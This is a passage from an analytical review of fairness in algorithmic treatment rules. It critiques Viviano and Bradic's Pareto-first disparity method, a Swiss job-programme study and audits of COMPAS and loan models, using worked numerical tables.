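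The result of an audit can also depend on which cue it uses to signal a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that the estimated gap between groups varies in size and direction across cues for the same group. An audit therefore measures the effect of a particular cue, such as the word "Black" or a particular first name, rather than the effect of being Black.

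The size of the effect also depends on the mix of cases. Young and Matthews oversampled the most urgent patients, who made up 16.8% of their triage sample but 5.9% of the emergency visits it came from. If a label changes recommendations mainly in ambiguous cases, as in the dizziness audit, the effect will be smaller in a hospital with few such cases than in an audit with many.

A causal effect of a label also isn't necessarily unfair, because sex can be medically relevant. Young and Matthews left pregnancy and prostate complaints out of their pairs because swapping the gender would have made no sense. For other conditions, someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether a different recommendation is justified.

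A hospital could learn more by using its own records. It would run the model on a representative sample of patients and calculate C from the recommendations. It would then change the label from group 1 to group 0 in group 1's records and run the model again. The average change in the chance of treatment is the rule part of the gap, and subtracting it from C gives the covariate part. Changing the label consistently is difficult because real notes contain many names, pronouns and other clues to a patient's group. The hospital would also have to record what the doctors did, since they may follow the model's advice more readily for some patients than for others.

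## Choosing a treatment rule by its predictive disparity

If an office finds a disparity under its current rule and wants a better rule, it must decide how much welfare to give up to reduce the disparity. Many methods choose the rule with the highest total welfare within a limit on disparity. Viviano and Bradic instead start by finding the Pareto-optimal rules, those for which no available alternative makes one group better off without making the other worse off. They then choose the one with the least disparity.

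### Two orders of priority

Viviano and Bradic explain their approach with an example. Everyone in a group gains the same amount from treatment, the office can treat only a fixed share of people, and unfairness is the difference between the groups' average gains. If the office treats nobody, neither group gains anything, so both this difference and C(π) are zero. But treating nobody isn't Pareto-optimal, because filling an empty place helps one group without harming the other.

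Suppose 600 men and 400 women compete for 510 places, and the course raises each man's chance of a job by 20 percentage points and each woman's by 10. The office can fill every place and equalise the two groups' average gains by treating 219 men and 291 women. The average chance of a job then rises by about 7.3 percentage points in each group.

An office that maximised total welfare while requiring equal gains would choose the same rule. The example is therefore a good argument against minimising disparity alone, but not against limiting it. The two orders lead to different rules when the office can reduce the gap only by making both groups worse off.

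Suppose instead that the course raises the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points for people with work experience and by 4 percentage points for everyone else. 50% of the men and 30% of the women have experience, and there are still 510 places.

| Rule | Men treated | Women treated | C (points) | Men's average gain | Women's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sex, no limit on C | 57.8% | 40.9% | +16.9 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
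| Ignores sex, C at most 10 points | 55% | 45% | +10 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Ignores sex, equal rates | 51% | 51% | 0 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Uses sex, equal rates | 51% | 51% | 0 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Uses sex, lowest possible C | 18.3% | 100% | −81.7 | 3.7 | 8.8 |

If the office may not use sex, only the first rule is Pareto-optimal. It treats everyone with experience and allocates the remaining places by lottery. With only one rule to choose from, the second step has no effect, and the gap stays at 16.9 points. Limiting the gap to 10 points leads to the rule from earlier sections, which gives experienced people an 80% chance and everyone else a 30% chance. Equal rates require a lottery that gives everyone a 51% chance. Both women and men gain less from the course as the rates move closer to parity.

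If the office may consider sex, equalizing treatment rates reduces the overall gain very little. The office treats all the experienced applicants and gives the 90 remaining places to 84 women and 6 men. Compared with the first rule, women gain 0.4 points more and men 0.3 points less. Equal rates reduced the overall gain much more in the third row because the office could not consider sex.

The last rule is also Pareto-optimal, because the office can't help the men without taking places from women. Restricting the choice to Pareto-optimal rules prevents waste, but it doesn't stop an analyst who minimises the signed difference from going far past parity.

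Viviano and Bradic prove that their rule has no more disparity than any other Pareto-optimal rule. A limit that forces disparity lower therefore requires a rule that leaves at least one group worse off than necessary, with no benefit to the other.

### Whether fairness is worth a loss to everyone

Viviano and Bradic's justification is the medical principle "first do no harm". They have in mind health and welfare programmes, where an authority might not want to make everyone less healthy for the sake of equality. The principle is a good reason to reject the third rule in the table, but Pareto-optimal rules can do harm too. Under the last rule, for example, men gain 3.7 points when they could have gained 10.3.

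*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* overstates what its method guarantees. It uses the same order of priority to decide which coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from their emissions, and compares communities with high and low rates of eligibility for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to the paper, the method ensures that no group gains while another is harmed. Pareto optimality doesn't ensure this, because moving from one Pareto-optimal rule to another normally helps one group at the other's expense.

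Bearth and colleagues reject this order. They look for the rule with the highest welfare among those that are fair, because a decision-maker may accept lower welfare in one group to improve fairness. They also argue that results that seem unfair can undermine trust in an algorithm and in the institution using it. Austria quickly dropped a pilot algorithm for unemployed people after strong public criticism over unequal treatment by gender and nationality.

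Under the Pareto-first order, an office can never make this trade. Even if parity lowered each group's welfare by only a hundredth of a point, the office would have to keep a 17-point gap. That seems too strict, especially when the welfare estimates are uncertain by several points. The welfare measure may also leave out something people value. If women care about an equal chance of a place, a rule that gets more of them into jobs doesn't necessarily make them better off.

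Viviano and Bradic allow for limits that an office has to obey. If the law requires C to be at most 10 points, they remove the rules that exceed this limit and look for Pareto-optimal rules among the rest. The dispute is therefore about limits that an office could choose to waive.

There is also a logical problem with the order. Consider three rules.

| Rule | Men's gain | Women's gain | Gap in treatment rates |
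|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 16 points |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 10 points |
| R | 7 | 7 | 12 points |

P is better than Q for both groups, so the office should prefer P to Q. Neither Q nor R is better than the other for both groups, so the office should prefer Q, which has the smaller gap. For the same reason, it should prefer R to P. These preferences form a cycle, which violates Viviano and Bradic's assumption that the decision-maker's preferences are transitive. The two-step procedure still selects R. But if P became unavailable, the office would switch from R to Q, even though neither rule had changed.

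### How the method works

The first step is to estimate how much each person would gain. Viviano and Bradic do this with the doubly robust scores described earlier for welfare disparity, which correct each person's predicted effect using the person's actual outcome.

The predictions should not depend on the outcomes they are meant to predict. In the entrepreneurship data, Viviano and Bradic therefore split people into five parts and make the predictions for each part with models fitted to the other four, a technique called cross-fitting. The remaining error in the welfare estimate depends mainly on the error in the predicted outcomes multiplied by the error in the estimated chances of treatment. Both errors can therefore shrink fairly slowly as the sample grows, at a rate of n^(−1/4), without spoiling the estimate.

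The second step is to find the Pareto-optimal rules. For a weight α between 0 and 1, the analyst finds the rule that maximises

αW₁(π) + (1 − α)W₀(π),

where W₁ is women's average gain and W₀ is men's. Any rule that maximises this sum must be Pareto-optimal, because a rule that was better for one group and no worse for the other would have a higher sum. The analyst repeats the calculation for about √n evenly spaced weights, which is about 18 for a sample of 335 people, and records the highest sum for each weight.

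This search can miss some Pareto-optimal rules. Suppose one rule gives men a gain of 10 and women a gain of 2, a second gives them 2 and 10, and a third gives each group 5. If these are the only options, the third is Pareto-optimal. But for every weight, one of the other two has a weighted sum of at least 6, while the third has a sum of 5, so the search never selects it. If the office could toss a coin between the first two rules, each group would gain 6 on average and the third rule would no longer be Pareto-optimal. The proof that the weights find every Pareto-optimal rule works when the office can mix rules in this way, but it can fail for the yes-or-no rules that Viviano and Bradic use in their main application.

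The third step allows for sampling error, since a rule that is Pareto-optimal in the population may look slightly worse than another rule in the sample. The analyst keeps every rule whose weighted sum comes within λ/√n of the highest sum for at least one weight. If λ is large enough, this set will probably contain all the Pareto-optimal rules, but if λ is too large, it will also contain many inferior ones. The theory doesn't give a value for λ. In the entrepreneurship study, Viviano and Bradic set λ at about one millionth, which is practically zero, so the theorem's guarantee that no Pareto-optimal rule is lost may not apply.

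In the last step, the analyst minimises C or |C| among the rules that remain. The analyst can calculate both from the same records. One way to minimise |C| is to find the best rule with C of at least zero and the best rule with C of at most zero, then keep the one with the smaller |C|.

These calculations are quick if people fall into a limited number of types and the office can give each type any chance of treatment, because the problem then reduces to about √n linear programmes. Rules that treat everyone above a threshold are harder to compute because there are many ways to divide people into treated and untreated. Software usually searches them by branch and bound, which discards sets of rules once it can show that none improves on the best rule found so far. If the analyst stops the search early, the software reports the largest possible distance from the true minimum. Viviano and Bradic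 show that stopping early adds at most this distance to the bound on the chosen rule's excess disparity.

### The entrepreneurship study

Viviano and Bradic applied the method to the 335 finalists for the entrepreneurship programme, of whom 53% had taken part. The outcome was whether a finalist worked in the startup after the programme ended. Participation wasn't random, so they adjusted for the finalists' recorded characteristics, including their average interview score. The rules again compare a weighted score with a threshold and admit at most 150 people.

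They repeated the exercise with two sets of covariates. Case 1 uses years to graduation, years of entrepreneurship, the startup's region, major and school rank. Case 2 uses only the interview mark and school rank. The rules in the table below can also use sex. The column for all finalists is the average of the other two, weighted by the shares of women and men.

| Case | Rule chosen for | Women in a startup | Men in a startup | All finalists | Weight on women |
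|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest total welfare | 37.6% | 27.2% | 30.0% | 0.27 |
| 1 | Least envy | 37.6% | 27.2% | 30.0% | 0.38 |
| 1 | Lowest signed C | 43.2% | 22.4% | 27.9% | 0.85 |
| 1 | Lowest absolute C | 43.3% | 20.8% | 26.8% | 0.92 |
| 2 | Highest total welfare | 35.1% | 23.5% | 26.6% | 0.27 |
| 2 | Least envy | 37.2% | 19.5% | 24.2% | 0.49 |
| 2 | Lowest signed C | 37.4% | 18.0% | 23.2% | 0.92 |
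| 2 | Lowest absolute C | 35.1% | 23.5% | 26.6% | 0.49 |

Sometimes a rule that minimises disparity has the same results as the rule with the highest total welfare. This is true of the rule with the least envy in case 1 and the rule with the lowest absolute disparity in case 2. But minimising the signed difference in case 2 lowered the share of finalists working in a startup by 3.4 percentage points.

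Viviano and Bradic see an advantage in not having to choose the weights in advance, since weights are hard to justify to the public. But choosing a disparity measure still leads to a weight, which the public may also find hard to accept. A weight of 0.92 means that one point of average gain for women counts as much as about 12 points for men.

The absolute form in case 1 favours neither group by design, yet it puts more weight on women than the signed form does, and men do worse under it. This can happen because C counts places while the weights apply to gains, so a rule can admit relatively fewer women but choose the ones who would benefit most. The search may also have stopped before it found the rule with the smallest gap, because Viviano and Bradic put a time limit on the solver for their own method, though not for the rules that maximise total welfare.

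The weights are not entirely reliable. In case 2, the rule with the least envy and the rule with the lowest absolute C have the same weight, 0.487, but different results. With that weight, the weighted average of women's and men's outcomes is 28.1% under the first rule and 29.1% under the second. If both rules maximised the weighted sum, the two averages would be equal, and neither rounding nor a slack of one millionth can explain a difference of one percentage point.

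Sampling error is a larger concern. There are only about 87 women, and roughly half of them took part. A simple comparison of those who did and didn't would estimate the programme's average effect on women with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Adjusting for covariates can reduce this error, and a comparison of two rules is more precise when they admit many of the same women. Even so, a difference such as 37.4% against 35.1% is weak evidence that one rule is better for women.

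The study also compares these results with rules that ignore sex. In case 1, the best such rule led to an estimated 28.8% of women and 28.5% of men working in a startup. When Viviano and Bradic also required women's average gain to be at least as large as men's, the estimates became 33.1% and 26.5%. Both are lower than the 37.6% and 27.2% under the rule that maximises total welfare and may use sex. They conclude that fairness constraints can harm both groups.

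That conclusion is correct for the two constraints together, but they have different effects. Once the rule has to ignore sex, requiring equal or larger gains for women helps women by 4.3 points and hurts men by 2. The main harm to women comes from the ban on using sex. An office legally bound by such a ban could compare only rules that obey it, which would exclude most of the rules in the table.

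### A simulation in which the rules passed parity

Viviano and Bradic tested the method on artificial data generated from their fitted model of the finalists, so they knew the right answer. Each of the 100 repetitions had 600 applicants and at most 150 places. They minimised the signed difference, C, for three kinds of rule. A linear rule sets each person's chance of treatment by adding up points for yes-or-no characteristics. A threshold rule treats everyone whose weighted score is high enough. A tree assigns treatment based on up to two questions about each person.

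The table compares the results with those of rules that maximise total welfare using utilitarian weights, which count each group in proportion to its size. Viviano and Bradic divide the gains by the share of people treated, so the gains are larger than the group averages.

| Kind of rule | Chosen for | C (points) | Men's gain | Women's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Lowest signed C | −33.5 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
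| Linear | Total welfare | +25.6 | 16.3 | 6.4 |
| Threshold | Lowest signed C | −62.4 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| Threshold | Total welfare | +14.3 | 16.6 | 7.7 |
| Tree | Lowest signed C | −35.5 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Tree | Total welfare | +30.9 | 17.0 | 6.3 |

A negative C means that women had the higher treatment rate, and all three rules chosen for the lowest C treated women at a much higher rate than men. If the office filled every place, a C of −62.4 would mean treating about 71% of women and 8% of men. The linear rule that maximises total welfare would treat about 6% of women and 32% of men. Viviano and Bradic describe their rules as the least unfair, but the threshold rule with a C of −62.4 is the most unequal in the table by the absolute measure.

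Women gained more under these rules than under the ones that maximise total welfare, but much of the movement past parity added little to their gains. When Viviano and Bradic gave the two groups equal weight and used a tree, C was +2.4 points, men gained 15.2 and women gained 8.3. Minimising C moved the gap to 35.5 points in women's favour, but women gained only 0.2 more and men gained 1.8 less. A threshold rule chosen with a strict limit on the difference in gains had a C of −13.7, and women gained 9.3 and men 14.6. Lowering C from there to −62.4 raised women's gain by 0.1 and reduced men's by 2.6. An office that wants to help women should look at their gains as well as their share of places.

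The simulation also included rules chosen for total welfare with a limit on C. The article describes this limit as at most 10/600, or 1.7 points, but the linear rule chosen this way had an average C of −13.2. This is hard to explain, because the same method without a limit favoured men by 25.6 points, so one would expect C to end up near the limit, not well past parity. This makes the comparison with this method less informative.

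There may also be a copying error. For threshold rules, the results for total welfare are identical to those for equal weights. In a similar table for 400 applicants in Viviano and Bradic's supplement, the results for total welfare are identical for all three kinds of rule, which is very unlikely by chance. The figure most likely to be affected here is +14.3.

With a smaller sample of 400 applicants, minimising C gave −19.7 points for linear rules, −46.4 for threshold rules and −32.7 for trees. The threshold rule passed the first step in the sample but was not Pareto-optimal in the population. Men gained 12.7 and women 5.3, less than the 14.4 and 5.5 they gained under a rule that limited the difference in gains.

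### Job programmes in Switzerland

Bearth and colleagues tested their fairness-first approach on data on 64,262 people in German-speaking Switzerland who were unemployed in 2003. Each person could be assigned to one of five kinds of programme or to none, and the outcome is how many of the next 31 months they worked. For fairness, they require the assignment to be independent of both sex and nationality (Swiss or foreign).

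Their main method changes the covariates before fitting a rule. For example, they replace each person's earnings with a rank within that person's group, so that a low-earning Swiss man and a low-earning foreign woman can have the same rank. They do this separately for age, earnings and whether the person has a degree, then fit a short decision tree. Afterwards they translate the tree's thresholds back into francs and years. These thresholds differ between groups, so a man and a woman with the same earnings can get different courses. An office that isn't allowed to use sex or nationality couldn't use this tree.

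They use Cramér's V to measure how far an assignment depends on sex and nationality. It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It would equal |C| if there were two groups of equal size and half of all people were treated. Like |C|, it doesn't show which group a rule favours.

| Assignment | Average months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| What caseworkers did | 14.53 | 0.065 |
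| Best predicted option for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| The same, with predictions adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that ignores them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with covariates and predictions adjusted | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| A computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

Adjusting the predictions for fairness reduced the average time in work by about 0.02 months, or less than a day. On this measure, the adjusted tree did as well as the tree that ignores sex and nationality, and was less than a day worse than the tree that uses them. Its dependence on sex and nationality was much lower than that of either tree.

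Fairness worsened outcomes only slightly here, partly because sending everyone to a computer course, which is perfectly equal, came within 0.04 months of the best tree. The trees sent most people to that course anyway. Equal treatment is likely to worsen outcomes more where people differ more in what helps them.

The study also did not limit the number of programme places. Every simulated rule assigned everyone to a programme, while caseworkers had assigned only about a quarter of people to one. The difference of more than three months between caseworkers and the simulated rules is therefore not a good measure of how well caseworkers chose. If computer courses had been scarce, the rules would have had to decide who should miss out, and making the rules fairer might have worsened outcomes more.

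The adjusted tree didn't achieve full independence. A statistical test still rejected independence, and Cramér's V was slightly higher than for the caseworkers' decisions. Bearth and colleagues adjusted each covariate separately, but combinations of covariates can still differ between groups. For example, men and women could have the same ranks for age and for earnings, while older women were low earners more often than older men. When the outcome was employment in the second year, or in the last 12 months of the data, the tests no longer rejected independence, but the loss in employment was slightly larger.

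Although the average loss is near zero, some people gain and others lose. Bearth and colleagues compared the adjusted tree with the one that ignores sex and nationality and grouped people by how the change affected them. About 90% of people were in a group with no change on average. In the other groups, 577 people lost an average of either one or about two months, and 595 gained similar amounts. The people in these groups were older and had earned less than the rest. Making the assignment fairer therefore mostly redistributed opportunities among people who already had weaker prospects.

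### Disparity among similarly accurate models

An office may find it easier to decide how much performance it can give up than how much disparity it can accept. Coston and colleagues give the example of a lender who can name an acceptable default rate but not an acceptable gap in risk scores. They therefore set a limit on a prediction model's average error, such as 1% above that of the model in use, and then search for the range of disparities among the models that meet it.

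Their algorithm minimises the disparity plus a penalty for exceeding the error limit. It repeatedly fits a model, then raises the penalty if the error is above the limit or lowers it if the error is below. The result is a random mixture of models, which they reduce to a mixture of at most two. To find the highest disparity, they run the same procedure with the sign of the disparity reversed.

The audit of COMPAS used data from Broward County, Florida. The alternatives to COMPAS were simple models based on age and the number of previous offences. Disparity here is the average risk score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants, so a positive figure means that Black defendants scored higher on average.

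| Defendants compared | Lowest disparity | Highest disparity | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

The first range includes zero, so the average scores could have been equal with almost no loss of accuracy. The disparity in COMPAS is above the whole range, which is strong evidence that accuracy did not require it. But the other two ranges are entirely above zero. Among people who did not reoffend, every model of this kind with similar accuracy gave Black defendants higher scores on average. The data leave out defendants who remained in custody, and Coston and colleagues did not correct for this.

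Missing outcomes can distort such an audit. Coston and colleagues also studied 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, so the researchers simulated outcomes for everyone and compared applicants from poorer and richer regions. Evaluating models only on funded applicants made their disparities look smaller than they were among all applicants. To avoid this, the researchers predicted the missing outcomes from those of similar funded applicants, which works only if the application data record everything that affected both funding and repayment.

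Models with similar accuracy can lead to different levels of welfare, because a model can predict unemployment well without identifying who would benefit from a course. When choosing a treatment rule, an office could limit lost welfare instead of error. Viviano and Bradic show that, under a technical condition, minimising disparity while requiring a minimum level of total welfare is equivalent to maximising total welfare while limiting disparity. An office could therefore use whichever limit it found easier to set.

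A limit on lost welfare would also restrain the signed difference, which Pareto optimality alone does not. In the example with 510 places, the highest average gain across all applicants is 8.76 points. The Pareto-optimal rule with the lowest C treats every woman and 110 men, and reduces the average gain to 5.72. If the office limited the loss to 5% of the highest gain, the lowest C it could reach would be about −14 points instead of −82. With the absolute form, it could reach parity without losing any total welfare.
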